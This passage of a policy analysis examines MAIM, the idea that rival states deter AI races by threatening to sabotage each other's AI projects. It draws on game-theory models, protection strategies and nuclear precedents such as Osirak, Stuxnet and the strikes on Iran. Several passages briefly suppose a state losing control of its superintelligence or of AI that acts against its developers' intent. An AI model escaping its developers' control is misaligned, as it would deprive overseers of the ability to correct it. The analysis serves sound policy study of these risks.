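The models only partly support them, because a government can fear a loss of 1,000 without having heard of MAIM. But a public promise to attack lowers the threshold, and governments can make promises much faster than they can set up inspections. After the promise is made and until inspections are in place, MAIM could make a mistaken attack more likely.

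Mueller is less pessimistic than either side of this argument. Wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years, and leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence would work less well for AI than for other disputes, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. If he is right, few governments would go to war on a suspicion of 1 per cent. He is more worried about small or secret attacks, which look safer but can grow into larger conflicts.

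### What game theory adds

Each model so far takes the other side's behaviour as given. Game theory studies what happens when both sides choose and each allows for the other's choice. Analysts often start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Here is an example with invented payoffs, the American one first:

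| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. They both end up with 2, although they would both have gotten 3 by cooperating.

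*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons made possible by AI, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, because being able to punish a betrayal in the next round often helps players cooperate.

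Root's result agrees with MAIM's prediction that states will sabotage one another's projects. It offers less support for the claim that the threat of sabotage deters, since the two countries sabotage each other instead of holding back out of fear. The result also depends on the choice of game. Rational players never cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so the question is whether the real race has similar payoffs.

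*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents another RAND model, which does not include sabotage. In the model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI. They are more likely to choose the faster pace when the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks seem larger than the benefit, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

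Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too, because a race would increase the risk of great-power war and of losing control of superintelligence. The table above would show a trust dilemma if the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival were 2 instead of 4, to reflect the risk of starting a war. Mutual cooperation would then be stable, but so would mutual sabotage, because a country that expected to be sabotaged would still choose sabotage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

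In his last version, Root adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and AI that doesn't do what its developers intended. He finds that these dangers could also give the two countries reason to cooperate on limiting the spread of AI.

Dangers that both states share affect the decision to race and the decision to attack. Suppose a racing state thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and that this would be as bad as success would be good. The gain *G* then falls from 100 to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. With an 80 per cent chance that sabotage stops the project, racing is worth at most 8. If holding back is worth 15, the state holds back without any threat of punishment. But if its rival also comes to fear a loss of control, and *L* doubles to 2,000 as a result, the rival needs only half as much suspicion to attack. Warnings about uncontrollable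 AI could therefore make states less willing to race but also quicker to attack anyone they suspect of racing.

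## Strategies that would protect AI projects from attack instead

MAIM works only while each superpower can wreck the other's AI projects, so its proponents want those projects to stay vulnerable. Other strategists, most of them at RAND, want governments to make attacking these projects unattractive, because they worry that an attack could turn the AI race into a war.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways to protect AI projects from attack into three approaches. A government can make attacks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the would-be attacker. He writes mainly about the United States and China deterring each other, but thinks most of his argument also applies to other attackers, including AI companies that might attack their competitors.

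### Making attacks fail

A government can protect AI projects by intercepting attacks, hiding the targets, hardening them or keeping spares, perhaps in an allied country. Hardening means making AI facilities, software or supply chains harder to disrupt. Each target needs a different kind of hardening, since the concrete that may protect a data centre from a missile won't stop someone from bribing a researcher.

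These measures don't depend on whether the attacker believes the defender's threats. But the defender has to pay for most of them in advance, even if nobody ever attacks. Duplicate sites and strict access rules also slow research down. The more a government values reaching advanced AI first, the less willing it will be to accept the delay.

Protecting only some of a project's weak points may achieve little. Suppose a project has five, of which four have a 99 per cent chance of withstanding an attack and the fifth has a 50 per cent chance. An attacker who knows this will choose the fifth and succeed half the time, however much the owner spent on protecting the others. Mueller recommends serious red teaming, in which a government's own experts plan attacks on its projects, because the worst weaknesses may not be obvious.

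A government could also destroy its rival's means of attack before the rival uses them. Such a preventive or pre-emptive attack between the United States and China could start a major war.

### Threatening retaliation

Threatening retaliation can look cheaper than protecting data centres. The United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China, and could threaten to use them if China attacked its data centres. Threats may also be the best option for a country too weak to defend its data centres.

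Threats to retaliate are hard to make credible. Nuclear weapons may discourage a large bombing campaign, but smaller attacks call for smaller punishments, and a government must convince its rival that it would carry them out. The government could announce exactly how it would respond to each kind of attack, though a precise line would again encourage salami slicing.

Mueller also gives the example of placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the reverse, building data centres far from population centres. Sabotaging a remote data centre is less likely to start a war, and is therefore easier to threaten.

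Threats of retaliation are weakest against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. Suppose that an attacker would gain 20 units from sabotaging a project and that retaliation would do it 40 units of harm. The threat deters only if the attacker thinks it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being identified. If that chance is only 10 per cent, the retaliation has to do more than 200 units of harm, and a threat that severe is hard to believe as a response to a spoiled training run. A defender that retaliated on weak evidence might also punish the wrong country.

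### Reassuring and rewarding the attacker

A government deciding whether to attack compares the likely result with what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state led by desperation into a disastrous war. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. The United States could try to make the future look better to them by being more open about its projects, exchanging technology, or letting American and Chinese companies develop AI together.

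Such offers have to overcome years of suspicion, and the United States could withdraw them later. Mueller thinks they work best when the benefits continue as long as the rival behaves well. Sharing technology may also improve the rival's ability to attack.

He treats MAIM's proposal to leave AI projects vulnerable as another form of reassurance. It would work only if rivals believed they could do enough damage to restrain the United States. American AI is spread among private companies and much of the equipment is duplicated, so making it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically difficult.

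Governments will probably combine the three approaches, although they can't maximize both protection and vulnerability. Mueller sees no drawback to getting better at tracing covert attacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, but admits that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it in order to attract investment.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

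Frelinger and Mueller developed the case for protection into a strategy for the United States called AGI Rideout. The name recalls the Cold War practice of building nuclear forces that could ride out a first strike. The United States would make its AI industry able to withstand an attack and prepare to counter new weapons that rivals might develop with AI. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

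*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, lists its main measures, including hardening and dispersing infrastructure, duplicating important parts of it and protecting key personnel. The government would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad.

The reviewer thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves. They criticize MAIM for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet they expect the new intelligence centre to notice dangerous applications in time. This is a fair point, but the centre would have an easier job. A new weapon usually has to be built and tested after the AI has designed it, which gives spies more to observe than a training run does. A false alarm would also be less serious, since it would lead to an unnecessary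 countermeasure rather than an attack.

The reviewer also doubts that Rideout would take as few resources as its inventors suggest, because engineers who work on resilience aren't improving models. But a RAND paper on AI competition suggests that resilience could become a national advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common.

### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would write this promise into its official doctrine. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries, and might work with China against dangers both fear, such as terrorists designing biological weapons.

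Mazarr would support these promises with better intelligence on foreign AI and with enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. But the main part of his programme is resilience. AI companies would disperse, conceal and defend their facilities. The rest of society would improve its cybersecurity, train the public, plan for disaster recovery and prepare to keep essential services running when some of their systems fail.

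Mazarr's strategy goes well beyond protecting data centres because he expects gradual progress in AI to bring a series of separate dangers. Someone might use AI to make a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, or a model might cause harm without anyone asking it to. The other superpower would be behind few of these incidents, so attacking its data centres would do little to prevent them.

He also thinks MAIM's threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But a saboteur trying to stop an intelligence recursion might need to hit only the few sites large enough to run one.

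The promises not to attack are the weakest part of the programme, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain control of the world would have a strong reason to break them. Mazarr accepts that promises alone can't solve the problem, and relies on gradual progress to keep either side from becoming that desperate.

If Rideout is wrong about the pace, resilience may not be enough. A country could protect all its data centres and still fall too far behind to catch up with a rival whose AI was improving itself. The anonymous reviewer makes this objection to him, warning that riding out the transition might only postpone "strategic irrelevance". Protection also doesn't stop a rival from losing control of its AI, and could make it harder for other countries to intervene if that happened.

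### The missile-defence treaty

Both sides draw on the Cold War. Mazarr wants AI facilities and the rest of society to be able to survive an attack, like the nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain as vulnerable to attack as cities were, and compare limits on protecting them to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

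The better comparison depends on what a protected AI project could do. A missile that survives an attack can only be used to retaliate, but an AI project that survives might invent a missile shield or a way to disarm the other side, so protecting it could threaten the rival much as missile defence did. If Fearon is right that even superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, a data centre is more like an ordinary industrial site, and protecting it is much less threatening.

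Mueller argues that most protective measures give a country little ability to attack, so they shouldn't alarm its rivals. But a government that believed superintelligence would be decisive would be alarmed anyway. It might also attack before the protection was finished, for fear of losing its last chance to do so.

The treaty is a useful precedent because it limited missile defence without banning it. It allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A defence of that size might have stopped a few missiles, but not an attack by a superpower.

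States could check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from a distance, since missile defences need large radars and launchers. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the Soviet government later admitted was a violation. A ban on underground data centres might also be enforceable, because satellites could probably detect the digging, but they could not show whether a company had repaired its software.

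The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted stronger defences against missiles from smaller hostile states. Russia objected, although the Americans said the defences weren't aimed at it. A limit on AI security could fail in the same way if one country strengthened its protection against criminals and its rival suspected another motive.

### If only missiles would work

*Against racing to AGI* describes a more immediate danger. If AI-assisted defences and better surveillance stopped both hackers and disloyal staff, a rival could stop the project only with missiles. It might then strike the wrong data centre, perhaps because the project's owner had started hiding its most advanced work, and risk a nuclear war without stopping the project.

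This could happen to some rivals sooner than others. Security that Chinese hackers could still defeat might already stop hackers from a less capable state, which would then have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. Cyberattacks may not be a dependable alternative even now. The same paper notes that very damaging ones have been rare, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces.

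Hardening could still reduce the number of attacks. In the earlier example, a government needed a suspicion of only 5 per cent to justify covert tampering, but 14 per cent to justify a missile strike with a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war. If hardening ruled out tampering, a government with a suspicion of 8 per cent would no longer attack. But any attack that did happen would be a missile strike, which is far more dangerous. Hardening is therefore safer if strong suspicions are rare, and more dangerous if rivals often believe that they are about to lose everything.

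### Security that stops terrorists but not superpowers

Leaving AI projects easy to penetrate would also be dangerous. Hackers who can tamper with a model can often copy it, and nobody can recall a copy that criminals or terrorists have obtained. Theft by a rival superpower is less clearly harmful to stability, since it narrows the gap in AI capabilities that would make the rival fear domination.

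Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want security that stops terrorists but not superpowers. They argue that threats can deter a powerful state but can't reliably deter a terrorist group. Specialists often rate the security of AI models on a five-level scale. Roughly, level 3 should stop organized criminals and disloyal employees, level 4 should stop most operations by capable states, and level 5 should stop even those states' greatest efforts. Hendrycks considers level 5 very hard to reach and much less important than level 3 or 4.

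According to *Against racing to AGI*, experts generally placed AI companies at security level 2 or 3 in 2025, and the companies were very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. Companies still at level 2 or 3 could improve their security considerably before the improvements interfered with MAIM. Level 4 might even help MAIM, because it would stop routine interference while leaving a determined superpower some chance of getting in.

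That level of security would be hard to maintain, however. As AI gets better at finding software flaws, criminal gangs might be able to exploit weaknesses that only a superpower could have exploited a year earlier. A superpower that stole a model might also fail to protect its copy.

Companies would have little reason to stop at level 4 if they could do better, and the government might not want them to stop there. IFP, a US think tank, recommends writing security guidelines to protect model weights from theft and testing them in a government facility. It would be odd for the government to develop such protection and then ask companies to stay vulnerable to attack by China.

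MAIM's proponents also favour some hardening. The essay in TIME urges the United States to make more of its own AI chips because the country depends heavily on Taiwan. This is sensible economic policy, but it would also make it harder for China to delay an American project by cutting off its chip supply.

A more practical compromise might be to protect the model from theft much better than the building from attack. This could work because stealing the model means getting a very large file out of the data centre, while sabotage only requires stopping the machines. A company could strictly limit what leaves its network but keep its electrical transformers and cooling equipment above ground, as most companies would anyway because it is cheaper. Covert tampering would become difficult, so a rival would have to start with more visible attacks. Terrorists could also attack the transformers, but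 this would cause a power cut without giving them the model.

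## Attacks on nuclear programmes under international inspection

Nobody has yet enforced a limit on AI by sabotage, but several states have bombed or sabotaged nuclear programmes in countries that also received international inspectors. In September 2025, three months after the bombing of Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The bombing's effect on inspections was only starting to appear at the time.

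Besides Iran in 2025, three earlier episodes show what can happen when force or spying operates alongside inspections.

| Episode | Delay gained | Effect on inspections | Effect on the target's will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's strike on Osirak, 1981 | Disputed, and over by 1991 | Continued, but missed the secret programme that followed | Probably stronger |
| UN inspections of Iraq, 1991–1998 | Twelve years, from war, sanctions and inspections together | Stopped for almost four years | Programme abandoned, ambition kept |
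| Stuxnet, around 2009–2010 | Probably months | Little | No sign of weakening |
| Strikes on Iran since 2025 | Unknown; early estimates ran from months to years | No access to the bombed sites | Unclear |

### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1970. Members of the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, under which the agency carries out inspections and keeps track of all their nuclear material.

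Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981). In the preamble, they noted that the IAEA considered its safeguards in Iraq "satisfactorily applied" and that Israel had never joined the treaty. They condemned the attack, told Israel to refrain from "any such attacks or threats thereof", and said that Iraq deserved redress, according to the online encyclopedia Palquest. But they imposed no sanctions. Five years later, the UN General Assembly complained in *Resolution 41/12* that Israel still had not committed to leave nuclear facilities alone, even those under safeguards.

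The attack also caused trouble for the IAEA. Its Director General told the UN Security Council that the agency's Board had taken up the matter two days after the strike. He regarded the safeguards system itself as a target. In 1982 the United States walked out of the agency's annual conference over a dispute about Israel's place there, and suspended its participation in the agency for several months.

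Historians still disagree about whether the strike on Osirak slowed Iraq down. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also forced it to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein increased the number of scientists and the funding for the work tenfold after the strike. The essay uses political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

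The case against the strike is stronger if Osirak was never much of a threat. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had tried to make it. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* describes Iraq's nuclear programme before 1981 as basically drifting, and says Braut-Hegghammer's research shows that the strike was counterproductive, which goes further than her own summary. Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981, and Saddam might have decided to build a bomb during the next seven years of fighting even without the strike.

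IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq after the strike, but they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq declared. They missed the secret programme, part of which was at the same nuclear centre as the ruined reactor. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack may stop a programme for a while but can also drive the work into secrecy and give the attacker a false sense of security.

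### Weapons inspectors and spies in Iraq

Iraq's secret programme came to light because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, the Security Council made Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and helped the IAEA choose sites to inspect. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, whether or not Iraq had declared the site.

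Inspectors found much more than the coalition's spies had. American planners had started the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors eventually identified more than twenty that had been part of the weapons programme. Even six weeks of heavy bombing had left much of the programme standing, which is a serious problem for any strategy that relies on intelligence services to find the target. Inspectors then supervised the destruction of what remained.

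The inspectors in Iraq had the threat of force behind them. Iraqi officials often blocked access to a site or removed documents, but gave way when the UN Security Council or the American government threatened consequences. In September 1991 a team of inspectors found papers about the nuclear weapons programme and refused to hand them back. Iraqi soldiers held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days, but the inspectors kept the papers. MAIM's proponents expect threats to produce inspections. Threats did so in Iraq in 1991, although the country had just lost a war and was under severe economic sanctions.

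UNSCOM had few staff of its own. It borrowed experts from governments, including some from intelligence services, and used an American spy plane. From the mid-1990s it also listened to the radio messages of Iraqi units it suspected of hiding weapons. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so information useful to inspectors could also help someone locate him.

In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. The *Post* later added that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling the UN. Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying for years, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss.

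In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the inspectors left. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for the next four days, and their targets included the security units that UNSCOM had been studying. For almost four years afterwards, Iraq refused to let the weapons inspectors return.

Of the four episodes, this one produced the longest delay. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and never restarted it. War, sanctions and inspections all contributed, but nobody can say how much of the twelve-year delay each caused. The inspections restrained Saddam, but the investigators concluded that he still hoped to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended.

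Losing the inspectors did the most harm to the countries that had used them for spying. Without regular reports from inside Iraq, American and British intelligence services relied on defectors, satellite pictures and old suspicions, and came to believe that Iraq had restarted its programmes. The inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no evidence of this, but they had only a few months before the belief led to a full-scale war over weapons that Iraq did not have.

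### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm was a quieter attack on Natanz, an Iranian plant that inspectors visited regularly. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted making it.

Natanz contained thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the useful kind of uranium from the rest. Stuxnet infected the computers that controlled the centrifuges and occasionally changed the centrifuges' speed, straining them until some broke. Meanwhile, it replayed normal readings to the operators. The Iranian engineers saw centrifuges failing but had no obvious reason to suspect sabotage, since the machines often broke anyway.

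Analysts usually estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. They think the Stuxnet worm hit six groups of 164, or 984 of the 8,692 centrifuges then at Natanz, which is the 11 per cent that MIRI's David Abecassis cites.

The delay is harder to estimate. If output depended only on the number of machines, losing 11 per cent of them for a year would mean losing about six weeks of production. But many of the centrifuges at Natanz were not yet in use. The number enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to under 3,800 in early 2010, a drop of 23 per cent, and had recovered to about 4,800 by November 2010. If Stuxnet caused the whole drop, a year at the reduced level would mean losing nearly three months of production.

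Officials in the Obama administration estimated that their wider cyber campaign delayed Iran's nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. They may have been counting centrifuges that Iran would otherwise have added. But Natanz produced enriched uranium faster in 2010 than in 2009, so the shorter estimates look more plausible.

The inspectors at Natanz could see the effects of the sabotage but not its cause. They had cameras at the plant, counted the centrifuges and measured the uranium, and outside analysts later used their figures to estimate the damage done by the Stuxnet worm. But the inspectors' task was to make sure that nobody diverted uranium to a weapon, and a broken centrifuge is not a violation. A small computer security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz.

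Iran didn't expel the inspectors over Stuxnet. Its relations with the agency worsened, especially after assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials accused the agency of passing information to saboteurs. But the inspectors kept their access to Natanz. A covert attack that the victim can treat as a technical problem may therefore do less harm to inspections than an open one.

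Stuxnet didn't persuade Iran to stop, either. In February 2010, around the time of the heaviest damage, Iran began enriching some uranium to a much higher level. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before the attack. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to remove about 13,000 of them and accept stricter inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement took about thirteen times as many centrifuges out of use as Stuxnet had broken. Iran might have conceded less without sanctions and the possibility of an attack, and the result depended on both sides keeping the agreement. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme again.

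### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack nine days later. By the end of the twelve-day campaign, Iran's three known working enrichment plants were destroyed or badly damaged.

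The attack came one day after the Board's vote, too soon for Israel to have planned it in response. But Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. Their accusation is understandable, because the attack showed states under inspection that bombing could follow a finding by the agency's Board within hours.

In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

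The old UN sanctions on Iran then returned through a procedure known as snapback, which the Security Council had created when it endorsed the 2015 agreement. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would only help the sanctions return, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August 2025, and offered a postponement if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran signed an arrangement with the IAEA for new inspections, but abandoned it after the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions.

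On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* says the attackers hit some nuclear sites in this war, while Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), a Reuters report, says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both could be right if the 2026 strikes were small.

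#### What the inspectors lost

Between the first attack and November 2026, inspectors from the UN nuclear agency visited only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power plant, which the bombing had not damaged. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the agency's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms. This is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriches it a little further, to about 90 per cent. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by then it had not done so for seventeen months.

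The last step, from 60 to 90 per cent, is short because most of the work comes before it. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind a weapon needs. To reach 60 per cent, a plant has to remove about 988 of the others. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 4 more. Bombing the plants therefore destroyed Iran's ability to enrich more uranium to 60 per cent, but may have left it with the uranium it had already enriched to that level.

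The inspectors also lost what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been. If Iran let them back in, they would have to find the uranium, weigh it, and confirm that none had gone missing before they could resume the monthly checks. They don't know where the new plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

Estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme differed from the start. A leaked early assessment by the American military put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months. The question remains unsettled because the inspectors, who are best placed to answer it, have not had the access they need.

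Delaying a nuclear programme by attacking it doesn't necessarily give other states more time to respond. Suppose a country would need 12 months to build a bomb and inspectors would notice after one month, leaving other states 11 months to respond. Now suppose an attack doubles the time needed to 24 months but also ends the inspections, and foreign spies take 20 months to notice a new attempt. Other states would then have only 4 months. These figures are invented, and spies might notice sooner, as Israeli intelligence has often seemed to know a great deal about Iran. But the example shows how a strike can cause a long delay, which is the most common measure of success, and still leave the attacker worse off.

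#### The position in December 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, and Grossi expected it to bring the inspectors back, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). The memorandum did not bring them back. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that talks had stalled by early December, while the two sides still exchanged strikes and the US navy blockaded Iranian ports. On 1 December President Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

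Each side blames the other for the lack of inspections. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran is legally obliged to grant access to the sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador replied that this was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

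Iran's most specific objection is that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. In a statement to the Board, its government asked whether the demand to inspect the bombed sites had any purpose other than gathering intelligence for another attack. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The objection isn't absurd, though it is convenient for a government that may have something to hide. An inspector who confirmed where the uranium was would also confirm where to bomb, and the United States has repeatedly threatened to attack again.

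It is unclear whether the attacks have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Members of parliament submitted a bill in September to leave the NPT (PressTV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal*, 2026). In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the Supreme Leader, called for a review of the country's defence doctrine and raised the idea of leaving the treaty, according to Novak's *Iran's Assembly of Experts Raises Prospect of NPT Withdrawal* (2026), from an outlet hostile to the government. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes the argument among Iran's leaders as intense. But the foreign ministry still says Iran will meet its obligations as long as it remains in the treaty. The talk of leaving could reflect a sincere change of mind or be a way to bargain.

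### What carries over to AI

A trained AI model is closely comparable to Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Both are the product of a great deal of expensive work, and both can survive the destruction of the plant that made them. The model is harder to track, because anyone with access can copy it and send the copy abroad. Its owner would still need chips to use it, as Iran would need centrifuges, but running a few copies of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did. An attacker who destroyed the data centre but missed the copies would be in a similar position to Israel and the United States in 2025.

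Attacks tend to drive nuclear programmes underground, but this applies less to AI projects. An enrichment plant can fit inside a tunnel and uses little electricity, while a frontier AI project is harder to hide, at least until companies learn to train models across many small sites.

An intelligence recursion might also be over in months, which is much less time than states had in these earlier cases. Israel had years to consider its attack on Osirak, and the makers of Stuxnet probably spent years developing it. Inspectors in Iraq needed four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. A short delay would therefore help a saboteur more than it did at Natanz, but a mistake about what a rival was doing would also be harder to correct in time.

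MAIM's proponents could also fairly object that counting only attacks underestimates how well threats work, because a successful threat usually leaves no attack to study. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organized nuclear weapons programme until 2003. That year, the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq over suspected weapons, and inspectors were uncovering Iran's secret nuclear plants. Iran may have stopped because it feared an attack, because it feared exposure, or both. If fear of attack played a large part, deterrence had a success that is not among the four episodes.

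The four episodes give a state less reason to expect that restraint will protect it from attack. Israel bombed Osirak even though Iraq had accepted safeguards on it. Iran's case is less clear, because it was enriching uranium to a level with little civilian use and the Board had just found it in breach. But other governments will have noticed that inspectors were due to visit Isfahan on the day the bombing began. If Chinese officials expect American sabotage whether or not they admit inspectors to their data centres, they have little reason to admit them.

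The attackers also asked for restraint only from others. Israel never joined the NPT, and the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, each superpower would give up the same kind of project it forbade the other, which might make the demand easier to accept. Each could also punish the other for cheating, something neither Iraq nor Iran could do.

The most important limit on the comparison is that in each episode, strong states attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. Even so, retaliation could do serious harm. In 2026 Iran responded by attacking American bases, shipping and the Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and one drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The war was still going on nine months later. China could do far more damage without using nuclear weapons.

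Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. The closest historical parallels to an attack on a superpower are two attacks on China's nuclear programme that were considered but never carried out. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet government about acting together against the programme, but the Soviets weren't interested, and China tested its first bomb the next year. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials asked how the Americans would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but decided against it. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 and only a small arsenal in 1969, whereas it now has several hundred warheads.

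## What a verification agency could add to deterrence, and what deterrence could cost it

A government that threatens sabotage needs to know which projects to attack, and its rivals need to believe that it won't attack the others. A verification agency, an international body that inspects AI facilities and reports whether states keep an agreement, could help with both. But states may hesitate to admit inspectors while a rival is threatening to attack the facilities the inspectors would visit.

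### What inspectors would add

In the earlier example, a government began with a 5 per cent suspicion, and its analysts flagged 80 per cent of recursions and 10 per cent of innocent projects. Now suppose that inspectors visit each suspected data centre and clear nine out of ten of the innocent projects that the analysts would have flagged. The false alarm rate falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that an alarm is right becomes

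(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81.

| | Spies alone | Spies and inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 1,000 situations | 95 | About 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 30% | 81% |
| Chance of flagging an innocent project at least once in ten reviews | 65% | 10% |

An alarm that is right 81 per cent of the time would justify a much riskier response. In the earlier figures, a missile strike with an even chance of starting a nuclear war was justified only if the attacker was at least 64 per cent sure that the other state was cheating, and spies alone would not have made it that sure. A state planning to cheat would therefore have more to fear.

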